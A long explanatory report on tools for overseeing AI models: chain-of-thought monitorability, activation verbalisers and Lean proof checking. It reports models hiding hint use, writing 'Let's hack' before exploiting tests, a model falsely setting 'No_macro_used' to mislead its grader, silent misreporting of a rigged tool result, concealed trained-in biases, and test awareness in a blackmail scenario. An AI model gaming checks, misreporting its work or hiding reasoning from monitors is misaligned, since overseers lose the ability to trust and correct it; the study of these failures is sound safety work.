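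In a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are what ordinary users see. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's downloadable models, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young reads this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, but the user is uninformed either way.

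Planted hints are artificial, and a model might respond to them differently than to influences in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for contradictions in answers to standard questions without hints. If a model answers yes to both "Is A longer than B?" and "Is B longer than A?", and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument was probably not the reason for the answer. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests but were still not fully faithful.

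### Why hard tasks may need the text

The best argument for relying on written reasoning is that it can be useful even when it is incomplete. A model can be swayed by a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its reasoning to plan a long, complicated operation.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the chain of thought serves as working memory for most language models. A model processes its input through a fixed series of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a result from the last layer in further calculation, the model has to write a token and read it back in.

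Suppose a model has 80 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation. If a task takes 1,000 steps, each dependent on the one before, the model needs at least 13 passes through its layers and has to write something after each pass to carry the result forward. Multiple-choice questions often need far fewer steps, so the hint experiments provide little evidence about long calculations like this one. Young also cites an earlier study in which shortening or altering the reasoning of Claude models affected their answers much more on some tasks than on others.

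A model that has to reason in writing may still not write clearly, since its tokens could in principle have a private meaning. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words roughly as people do, because the models first learned from human writing. Models also often explain their reasoning when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. A program that reads the chain of thought can flag such a sentence for a person, even if the text omits half of the model's reasons.

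A model's written reasoning is *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour that matters, even if it isn't fully faithful to how the model reached its answer. One way to measure this is to have models misbehave in a test environment and count how often a monitor notices. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an approximation that takes less work, in which another language model rates how legible the text is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers. These ratings can show that a model's reasoning is getting harder to follow, but an argument that looks clear and complete can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

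### How the text can become less informative

The argument from working memory depends on how developers build and train their models, and both can change.

Training for correct answers can make the text less like ordinary language, as it did in the maths experiment. Shorthand like that in GPT-6 Astra's puzzle-game notes may help the model, or at least not hinder it, but it slows overseers down.

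Training for readable or harmless-looking text carries a different risk. As with training against a tampering detector, a model penalised for mentioning cheating may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. Training the answers to look good may also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Kirchner and colleagues gave this as a reason to have a separate model write the legible version, as Kim and Lee later did.

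The same risk complicates the case for showing users a model's raw reasoning. Users could notice and report problems, but Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer will want the reasoning to look respectable if the public can read it. Hidden reasoning may therefore stay more informative for the developer's own monitors, though everyone else then has to trust the developer's account of it. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend either option.

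Rewarding only the answer doesn't reliably produce honest reasoning either. Young reports that training in the Anthropic study made the models' reasoning only modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off. When models learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Some designs also let a model do more of its work without writing. A *looped* model sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. With four loops, the 80-layer model in the example could perform 320 steps per token, and its 1,000-step task would take four passes instead of 13. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used this technique in Astra. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the method until the reasoning steps were completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo,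 a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

In short tasks, a model may not need any of this to hide a harmful decision. Deleting the wrong folder takes one command and hardly any planning. Korbak and colleagues accept that some serious harms may require little reasoning, especially as people hand more important work to AI systems. They also accept that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have caused the harm without writing out its reasoning.

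### OpenAI's measurements of Astra

Korbak and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, recommended that developers publish monitorability measurements and weigh them when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI published such measurements for Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's technical documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

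OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection behind alignment, the company's main safeguard. These are the company's own tests, but it had little reason to exaggerate a result that reflects badly on its product. The overview also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. That claim is more convenient for OpenAI, and it is harder to confirm from the model's written reasoning now that the reasoning reveals less. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. One candidate is reading the model's activations directly.

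## Activation verbalisers: turning internal numbers into sentences

A model computes activations whether or not it writes down its reasoning, so an overseer who could read them would not have to rely on the chain of thought. But each activation is a list of thousands of numbers. An *activation verbaliser* is a language model that learns to describe another model's activations in words. One prominent design is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code, then rebuilds the input from that code, which in this design is English text.

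### From numbers to text and back

The method starts with three copies of the same language model. The *target* is the model under examination, and it stays unchanged. The *verbaliser* receives one activation from the target, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through, inserted into its prompt where the numbers for an ordinary token would go. It then writes four or five short passages about the activation. The *reconstructor* receives only these passages and produces a new list of numbers.

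Training makes the new list as close as possible to the original. If h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text and AR(z) is the reconstruction, the loss is:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

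FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. A text about greenhouses produces (1, 0) and a poem produces (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. The reconstructor turns the verbaliser's description of the greenhouse activation into (0.96, 0.28), an error of 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. For the poem, it produces (0.47, 0.88), an error of about 0.24. The loss is the average of the two errors, 0.16, so the FVE is 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.5 = 0.68.

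The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which uses each error to calculate how to adjust the reconstructor's parameters. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. If another description of the greenhouse activation had led to a reconstruction of (0.8, 0.6), with an error of 0.40, training would shift the verbaliser towards the first description, which had a smaller error.

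### Why the text stays readable

The loss measures only how closely the reconstructed numbers match the originals, not whether the sentences in between are true. If "a manual for aquarium owners" happened to lead the reconstructor to (0.96, 0.28), it would score as well as a true description of the greenhouse text. Gibberish could also score well if the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code.

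A *warm start* helps keep the text in English. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 summarised many text snippets. The researchers then trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of its snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This brought the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

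The other addition is a penalty for drifting from the writing style of the warm start. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe it as a measure of how far the verbaliser's next-token probabilities have moved since the warm start. Training trades this penalty off against better reconstruction.

A drawback of the warm start is that the verbaliser begins by imitating guesses made from the text, because the researchers asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be tracking at the end of each snippet. In the terms of the SmartVault example, this early training resembles that of a human simulator, although the aim is a direct translator.

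Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions for a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the words' ordinary meaning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found much the same with a verbaliser for an open model. A typical paraphrase by an outside model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in the description of a different conversation would. Shuffling the individual words moved it 15.2% as far, and about one paraphrase in twenty moved it further than that, for no reason a reader could see.

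### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

Researchers can test whether a description is related to the model's behaviour by editing the description and observing what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

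The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a list of numbers representing only the edit. They added a scaled copy of this list to the model's activation at the line break. When the scaling was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. This *steering* worked about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

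Adding numbers derived from the word "mouse" might make any model more likely to write "mouse", but a second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. When the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded". After steering with the edited descriptions, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random push.

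So the reconstructed numbers can influence a choice in the direction of the edit. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the model may have responded as if its prompt had stated that even numbers carry a penalty. In that case, the result wouldn't show that the original activation represented a belief about rewards. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

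### Russian replies and a rigged calculator

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the reply was in Russian, and the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the coming reply and almost never any other foreign language.

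This pattern suggested that the model had learned to look for a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most convincing of the case studies because the examples exist independently of the verbaliser, and a search by anyone with access to the data could have found none.

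In another case, the model had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool ran and then relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graph also showed that the early 491 contributed more than the tool's 492. It is also an estimate, but it doesn't use the verbaliser's text.

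### Unspoken awareness of a test

Developers test models in invented scenarios, and the results may be misleading if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. In the published example it didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

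To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model grade the descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if even one of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, Anthropic found awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% of ordinary conversations. Sampling more tokens would probably have raised all of these figures, so they are useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how often the model detects a test.

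The researchers had no ground truth to check the tool against, because nobody can observe what the model represents about its situation except through tools like this one. They therefore changed things that ought to affect the model's awareness of being tested. Measured awareness was higher on most tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote test questions to look more natural, it stayed level or fell.

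These results support the claim that the verbaliser tracks something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld argue that this difference might be the artificial style of the prompt or the format of a benchmark, and either would produce the same results in all three comparisons. A model can detect that a question looks like an exam without representing that someone is testing it.

In some transcripts from the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test, and the verbaliser detected awareness less often than the written text revealed it. This is partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it, so an overseer can't treat the absence of suspicion in the descriptions as evidence that the model was unaware.

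Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer using the verbaliser to asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, because a question may prompt the model to work out something new, and because a deceptive model could lie. They speculate that a verbaliser given one activation has less opportunity to draw extra conclusions.

### An audit with a planted answer

The auditing test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to behave oddly for a known reason. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if its report identified the common cause of the odd behaviours.

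Without access to the training data, agents succeeded in 12–15% of runs with the verbaliser and in under 3% with other tools. In a typical success, the agent prompted one of the odd behaviours and found a description that labelled it as a known reward-model bias.

Repeating the investigation could help. If runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of producing a correct report, ten runs would produce at least one about 75% of the time. But the overseer would still have to recognise which reports were correct.

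The test probably overstates the verbaliser's ability for two reasons. First, the researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had located the relevant information. A verbaliser for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not their common cause, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the verbaliser started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights contained traces of the fictional study. Some of its explanation may have come from those weights instead of the activation.

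The verbaliser did not help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. These agents found the answer almost immediately by searching for "reward model". It did help agents that could search the data from every stage, because they mostly looked in the later stages and missed the documents.

### Oracles trained on known answers

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Its developers train it on examples with known answers. For instance, they instruct a model to discuss quantum mechanics, take an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to answer "quantum mechanics" when asked "What is the topic?" *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that a widely used set of oracles was trained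 on about a million such examples.

An overseer with a specific suspicion can ask an oracle about it directly, whereas an autoencoder's verbaliser may never mention the subject. But the oracle's training examples cover only questions that people could already answer, and the question itself gives the oracle a hint. An oracle asked whether the model treated the user as Russian could answer "yes" only because the question makes that plausible. The verbaliser's repeated references to Russian are better evidence because nobody asked it about the language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%.

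Researchers often test both tools with a secret-word game. They train a model to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without writing it. The tool has to name the word from the model's activations, and the researchers can check its answer because they know the word.

In Torrielli and colleagues' tests, four oracles were right in 17–65% of attempts. The oracles' stated confidence didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. One oracle stated 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer about the word "blue". Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often each answer came back worked better, giving 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. If an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each of them works better still.

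Training an oracle on a model that keeps a word secret can also make the oracle worse at naming that word. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) report this result in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, having expected the opposite. In the clearest case, oracles trained on the ordinary model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for those trained on models with the same secret. The word was still detectable inside the oracle, which had apparently learned not to report it, possibly because a word present in every training example doesn't help answer any of the questions. The differences were smaller when the secret-keeping models had learned to refuse all questions about the word.

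Neither experiment tested autoencoders, so the numbers don't apply to them directly. If autoencoders develop similar blind spots, an auditor could use a verbaliser trained on an earlier version of the model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that a verbaliser usually still works after its target is lightly retrained. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only in the largest of four models.

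### Invented details

The most obvious weakness of verbalisers is *confabulation*, in which a description can contain a specific claim that sounds plausible but is false. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives an example in which the original text announces a Korean-language event with "Cornell gift cards" for the winner. The description correctly identifies the promotion of Korean studies at an American university, but names Berkeley and Loyola Chicago rather than Cornell.

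Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a verbaliser's claims about the theme of a text were true more often than its claims about names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens. They therefore advise people to read for repeated themes and to confirm any finding by another method. Reading for repeated themes helped in the Russian case, where the theme recurred over a long stretch of text, but it is less useful when the finding is a detail, such as which file an agent intended to delete.

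Reconstruction improved as training continued, but confabulation didn't decline. Its rate stayed roughly level on Claude models, and Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report that it grew during ordinary training on three families of open models. They slowed the growth by having the reconstructor predict the range of activations that fit a description instead of a single activation. When the reconstructor predicts only one activation, a description that narrows the possibilities to two distinct cases may score no higher than a vague one with the same average.

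At the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the text and reward accurate claims. This substantially reduced false claims, with little loss elsewhere. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the verbaliser became vague. It described the Korean event as an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is true but tells the reader little.

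The judge can only check claims about the text and what comes next, so it ignores claims about the model's intentions, which an overseer most needs. A verbaliser trained this way will make fewer visible mistakes, and readers may then trust its unverified claims more, even though nobody has tested whether those claims have improved.

### Reading the activation or the text

A verbaliser might also add nothing to what a reader could learn from the transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual objection, *text inversion*. An activation contains information about nearby words, so a verbaliser could recover those words and comment on them.

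To test how well activations can be reconstructed from the text alone, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for a verbaliser that received activations from the same 12 positions. So a high FVE is weak evidence that a description contains anything beyond the visible text. The 12-position verbaliser also copied runs of 11.2 tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that their verbalisers can't copy everything, because a description is shorter than most of the texts they train on, but a description still has plenty of room for the last dozen tokens.

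Other experiments show that verbalisers' descriptions can contain information that is not in the text. In the secret-word game, the word never appears in the transcript, yet *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* found the word in the descriptions at 14–27% of token positions. The verbalisers had never been trained on these secret-keeping models.

For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", Blasi Núñez and colleagues took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". No text had produced the result, so the verbaliser had no source text to reconstruct. At the best position, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the fourth word ("queen" in this example), and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. When they counted only analogies where the third word alone never led to the fourth, the fourth word still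 appeared in 77–82% of descriptions.

Whether this extra information helps an overseer depends on what else the overseer has. Bazzani and Mossing had the small model Qwen3-8B estimate an author's age, native language or historical period, and it was usually more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing also cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which verbalisers were no better than the transcript for predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

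### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue mainly that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description that links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then interprets it as a decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right numbers from the link to those words alone. If so, the interpretation could be true, false or missing without affecting the score.

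Denamganaï tested part of this argument on one open model. He used the reconstructor to compare original descriptions with alternatives, and the description that produced numbers closer to the real activation won. When the alternatives described other conversations, the original won all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed only by one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the original won only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

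The next table shows how far each change moved the reconstruction away from the true activation, on average, measured as an angle.

| Change to the description | Added error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, all claims unchanged | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

Rewording a description while keeping it true damaged the reconstruction about 30 times as much as a false claim did. The reconstruction seems to depend mostly on how much of the wording changes and hardly at all on whether the description is still true.

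The 60.2% is less certain than the angles. It comes from 35 conversations and has a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%. Denamganaï also assumed that the original description was true. Verbalisers confabulate, so the original claim was probably false in some pairs too, which would pull the result towards 50%. All the altered claims were about the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method distinguishes true and false claims about a model's plans. Still, the score barely detects errors in claims about the conversation, which a reader can check, so these results give no reason to trust it on claims that nobody can check.

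The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that editing the descriptions changed the model's rhymes and numbers, so at least some explanatory words matter. Šekrst and Geld answer that this evidence came from steering the model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree in practice. They acknowledge that their objective doesn't require true descriptions and that a verbaliser might infer things the activation doesn't contain, and they present the verbaliser as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other means.

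An activation verbaliser's descriptions are hardest to check when they concern a model's intentions, which is where checking matters most. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Anyone who reads the script can confirm that it contains a macro and that the variable's value is wrong. According to the verbaliser's descriptions, the model was also trying to mislead whoever graded its work, but there is no comparable way to confirm that.

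### What longer training does

Bazzani and Mossing published evaluations in November 2026. These are partly the developers' own, since Mossing works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original paper. They trained verbalisers for Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks that resemble audits. In one, a broken tool leads the model to invent a result without admitting it, and a judge looks for signs of this in the verbaliser's descriptions, such as "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged only about 1% of honest transcripts. However, the results varied too much between training runs to compare verbalisers, and a description might mention the invention simply because the transcript shows that the tool failed.

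An improved verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions, and the last stage of its training rewards accurate claims. It beat the standard version on most of the tests. It was no better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, possibly because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

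Every score rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, verbalisers kept improving at finding secret words, but they got worse at naming the method behind a maths answer and at recognising the period of a historical text. Reconstruction improved throughout. This is probably because a description has limited space, and longer training fills it with whatever helps to rebuild the numbers, even if it is less useful to an auditor. A developer who stopped training when the FVE levelled off could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool than one who stopped earlier.

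The computation required also limits the method. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce about five million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the computation by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging made invented results easier to find until the stretch became longer than the invented passage. It made secret words harder to find because they showed up mainly at one position. The best length depends on what the overseer is looking for, which is often unknown at the start of an audit.

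## Machine-checked proofs: output that a program can verify

A program called a *proof assistant* can check every step of a mathematical proof without relying on the author. This can put an overseer in a much better position than reading a verbaliser's description of a model's intentions, which the overseer usually has nothing to test against. AI developers now use a proof assistant called Lean to support mathematical claims that few people could check by reading.

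### How Lean checks a proof

The author writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. This short example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (k m : Nat) : 2 * k + 2 * m = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line is the statement that the sum of 2k and 2m is twice another number. "Nat" stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so 2k and 2m can be any two even numbers. The second line is the proof. It rewrites the right-hand side using an earlier theorem, a(b + c) = ab + ac, which makes the two sides identical.

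Lean processes this in two stages. A large body of software expands the short command into a complete proof in which every step applies a basic logical rule. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. A bug in the larger software should therefore lead to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem. If someone added 1 to the right-hand side of the example, no command would produce a proof that the kernel accepts.

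The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote it. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small enough for specialists to study, and programmers have written independent checkers that repeat its work. One project listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, runs the kernel on every contribution so that "a careless or even adversarial agent cannot poison the library". This keeps out false theorems, but an agent could still contribute a true theorem with a misleading name.

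### What the kernel leaves to people

The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement accurately expresses the problem to be solved, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out.

Suppose the greenhouse grower wants the air to stay within 2 degrees of the 24 °C target. A programmer might express this as "the squared difference is at most 4", which treats air that is too warm and air that is too cold alike. For air at 10 °C, Lean accepts the following:

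```
theorem air_is_fine : (10 - 24)^2 ≤ 4 := by decide
```

The air is 14 degrees too cold, and 14² is 196. But Lean treats plain numbers as natural numbers unless something in the text indicates another type. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction returns 0 when the ordinary answer would be negative. 10 − 24 is therefore 0, and the theorem means only that 0 ≤ 4. If the programmer writes `(10 - 24 : Int)`, which selects the integers, the statement becomes false and the kernel will reject any proof of it.

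This is deliberate. Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Lean's designers had to choose one for 2 − 3. For the same reason, they defined division by zero as 0. Neither choice leads to a contradiction, but both can surprise a reader. For example, "failures ÷ tests ≤ 0.01" is true of a sensor that nobody has tested, because 0 ÷ 0 is 0.

Definitions can cause the same problem in a way that is harder to see. A theorem about "safe" plans depends on how the file defines "safe", and that definition may depend on ten others. A theorem can also have a condition that nothing meets, which makes it true whatever it concludes. For example, any claim about every vent that is both fully open and fully shut is true, because no such vent exists.

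The reader also needs to know the proof's axioms, the statements it uses without proving them. Most mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms. An author who added 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom could prove anything, but Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, so this is easy to detect. The same list reveals any use of "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. When OpenAI released ten formal proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no uses of "sorry". Software can do these checks, but judging the statement and its definitions takes someone who knows the subject.

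### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians have asked whether the equations allow a smooth flow to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof roughly 88 hours after the project began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. OpenAI published the Lean proof with a paper in ordinary mathematical language.

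Anyone can run the Lean check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes. A reader could easily assume that the check also covers the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that it doesn't. One estimate in the paper concerns a function F and a second function, N⁻¹F, that solves an equation involving F. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m. The two versions are then:

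Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative for the same conclusion. The paper adds up terms that shrink with the third power of frequency, while the Lean proof uses terms that shrink with the fourth power, which is why it needs the extra derivative. Elsewhere, a bound involving the fluid's pressure has a different formula and a substantially different proof in the Lean version.

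A school-level example from the same article shows how this can happen. The researchers gave Astra a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was right.

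The usual procedure makes such substitutions likely. The model writes a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it, but no step compares the result with the written argument. If that argument is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so any proof that passes must be a different one.

The mismatch matters little to whether the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters more to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse its stronger estimate, which would still need ordinary peer review.

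The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that the solution must appear in an approved academic outlet, withstand at least two years of scrutiny and gain broad acceptance. That rules out an official verdict before late 2028, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. In November 2026 the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a result that involves no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, so outsiders could not repeat the whole check.

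### How often translation changes the meaning

The two Navier–Stokes mismatches don't give an error rate, because Bastounis and colleagues searched for mismatches rather than taking a random sample. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem (determining whether a given program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case. At most, this rules out a translator that is always right. A translator could still be right 99% of the time on the texts people actually write.

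To measure the rate, specialists would have to compare a random sample of formal statements with the originals by hand. Having an AI system translate the Lean code back into English wouldn't avoid this work, since someone would have to check that translation too. Such a study should count errors in statements separately from errors in proofs, because only a changed statement means that Lean has certified a different theorem from the intended one.

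In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The proof covers only the first half of the official problem, and its Lean code runs to about a million lines. To check the statement, five outside physicists convened by the company examined whether the Lean version corresponded to the official problem. In November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They also wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page paper.

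A reader can judge what the theorem means from its statement and the definitions behind it, and can rely on the kernel to check the rest of the million lines. Because OpenAI chose the committee, others have reason to repeat its assessment. They can do so because the committee published the code, though not the paper.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, or roughly 156 if each group has one main result.

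OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. Lean's kernel catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company credits an internal audit with finding the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

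Outside checks have covered only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them.

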